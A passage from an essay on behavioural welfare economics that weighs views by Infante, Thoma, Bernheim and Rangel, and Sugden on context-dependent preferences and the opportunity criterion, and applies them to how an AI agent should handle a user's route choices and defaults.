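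One can also accept that true preferences sometimes depend on context, and ask why a particular choice does. If Joe takes the cake because he didn't notice the fruit at the back, pointing out the fruit corrects an error. If a good display makes him enjoy his food more, the display is part of what he is choosing. Drawing on the economist Michael Bacharach, Infante and colleagues suggest that Joe may see himself as choosing between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back". His choices then look inconsistent only to someone who treats cake at the front and cake at the back as the same thing.

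This reply seems the most useful for an agent. The people who preferred voice commands when eating alone and a tablet when eating in company knew what they wanted. So does someone who walks by the road in the morning and through the park in the evening, if they like the park only when they aren't rushed. An agent that averaged the two walks to find a single "true" preference would get at least one of them wrong. An agent should record the context with each choice and look for the cause of a difference before treating it as an error.

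In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) accepts part of the critique. She argues that hidden preferences could be either real mental states or what people would want under ideal conditions. If they are real, everyone who makes inconsistent choices is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are only hypothetical, they may have little to do with the actual person. For example, someone who already knew everything might have no wish to read, but reading may still be in their interest now.

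Thoma proposes starting from what a person cares about for its own sake and calling a choice mistaken only if their reasoning from there went wrong. She defends a method by Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that can work this way. After discarding clear mistakes, it ranks one option above a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. Joe sometimes takes the cake and sometimes the fruit, so the method ranks neither above the other unless one of those choices was clearly a mistake.

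Naik and Reck try to fill such gaps by giving weight to each of the conflicting preferences or by guarding against the worst case. They assume that one of the preferences is the true one, even if nobody can know which. Infante and colleagues would reject that assumption in Joe's case.

### Protecting opportunities

Sugden draws a more radical conclusion, though Thoma argues that his critique doesn't require it. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden ranks only sets of options, not individual options by how good they are for a person. Under his "opportunity criterion", a person is better off whenever they keep every option they had and gain at least one more. Each person can see that this serves their interests, whatever they turn out to want. Sugden addresses his advice to citizens, not to a policymaker who chooses for them.

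Under the criterion, an agent would keep the park route available and easy to return to, and would never block it on the grounds that the walker is probably biased. The agent could also look for routes the walker didn't have before, such as a gate that shortens the path through the park. It would not need to find out whether the detour was a preference or a mistake. A quality the user had never mentioned would be safe as long as the user could still choose an option that had it.

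But the criterion can compare two sets only if one contains everything in the other. If roadworks force the agent to give up either the park route or a route along the river, the criterion can't determine which one to keep. It can't rank defaults either, because employees can choose from the same contribution rates whether the default is 1% or 6%. Yet in the example of the three employees, the 1% default is at least twice as costly as the 6% default.

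It also leaves out the effort of choosing. A list of 200 routes to the office counts as an improvement on a list of two, even for someone who hired an agent to avoid reading through options. Nor does it count correcting a false belief as an improvement. The walker who thinks the road takes 19 minutes could already take it, so telling them that it takes 12 doesn't add a route.

The agent would still have to decide which route to show first. If the walker behaves like Joe in the cafeteria and takes whatever is at the top, the agent's decision determines how they get to work, and the opportunity criterion doesn't help the agent make it.
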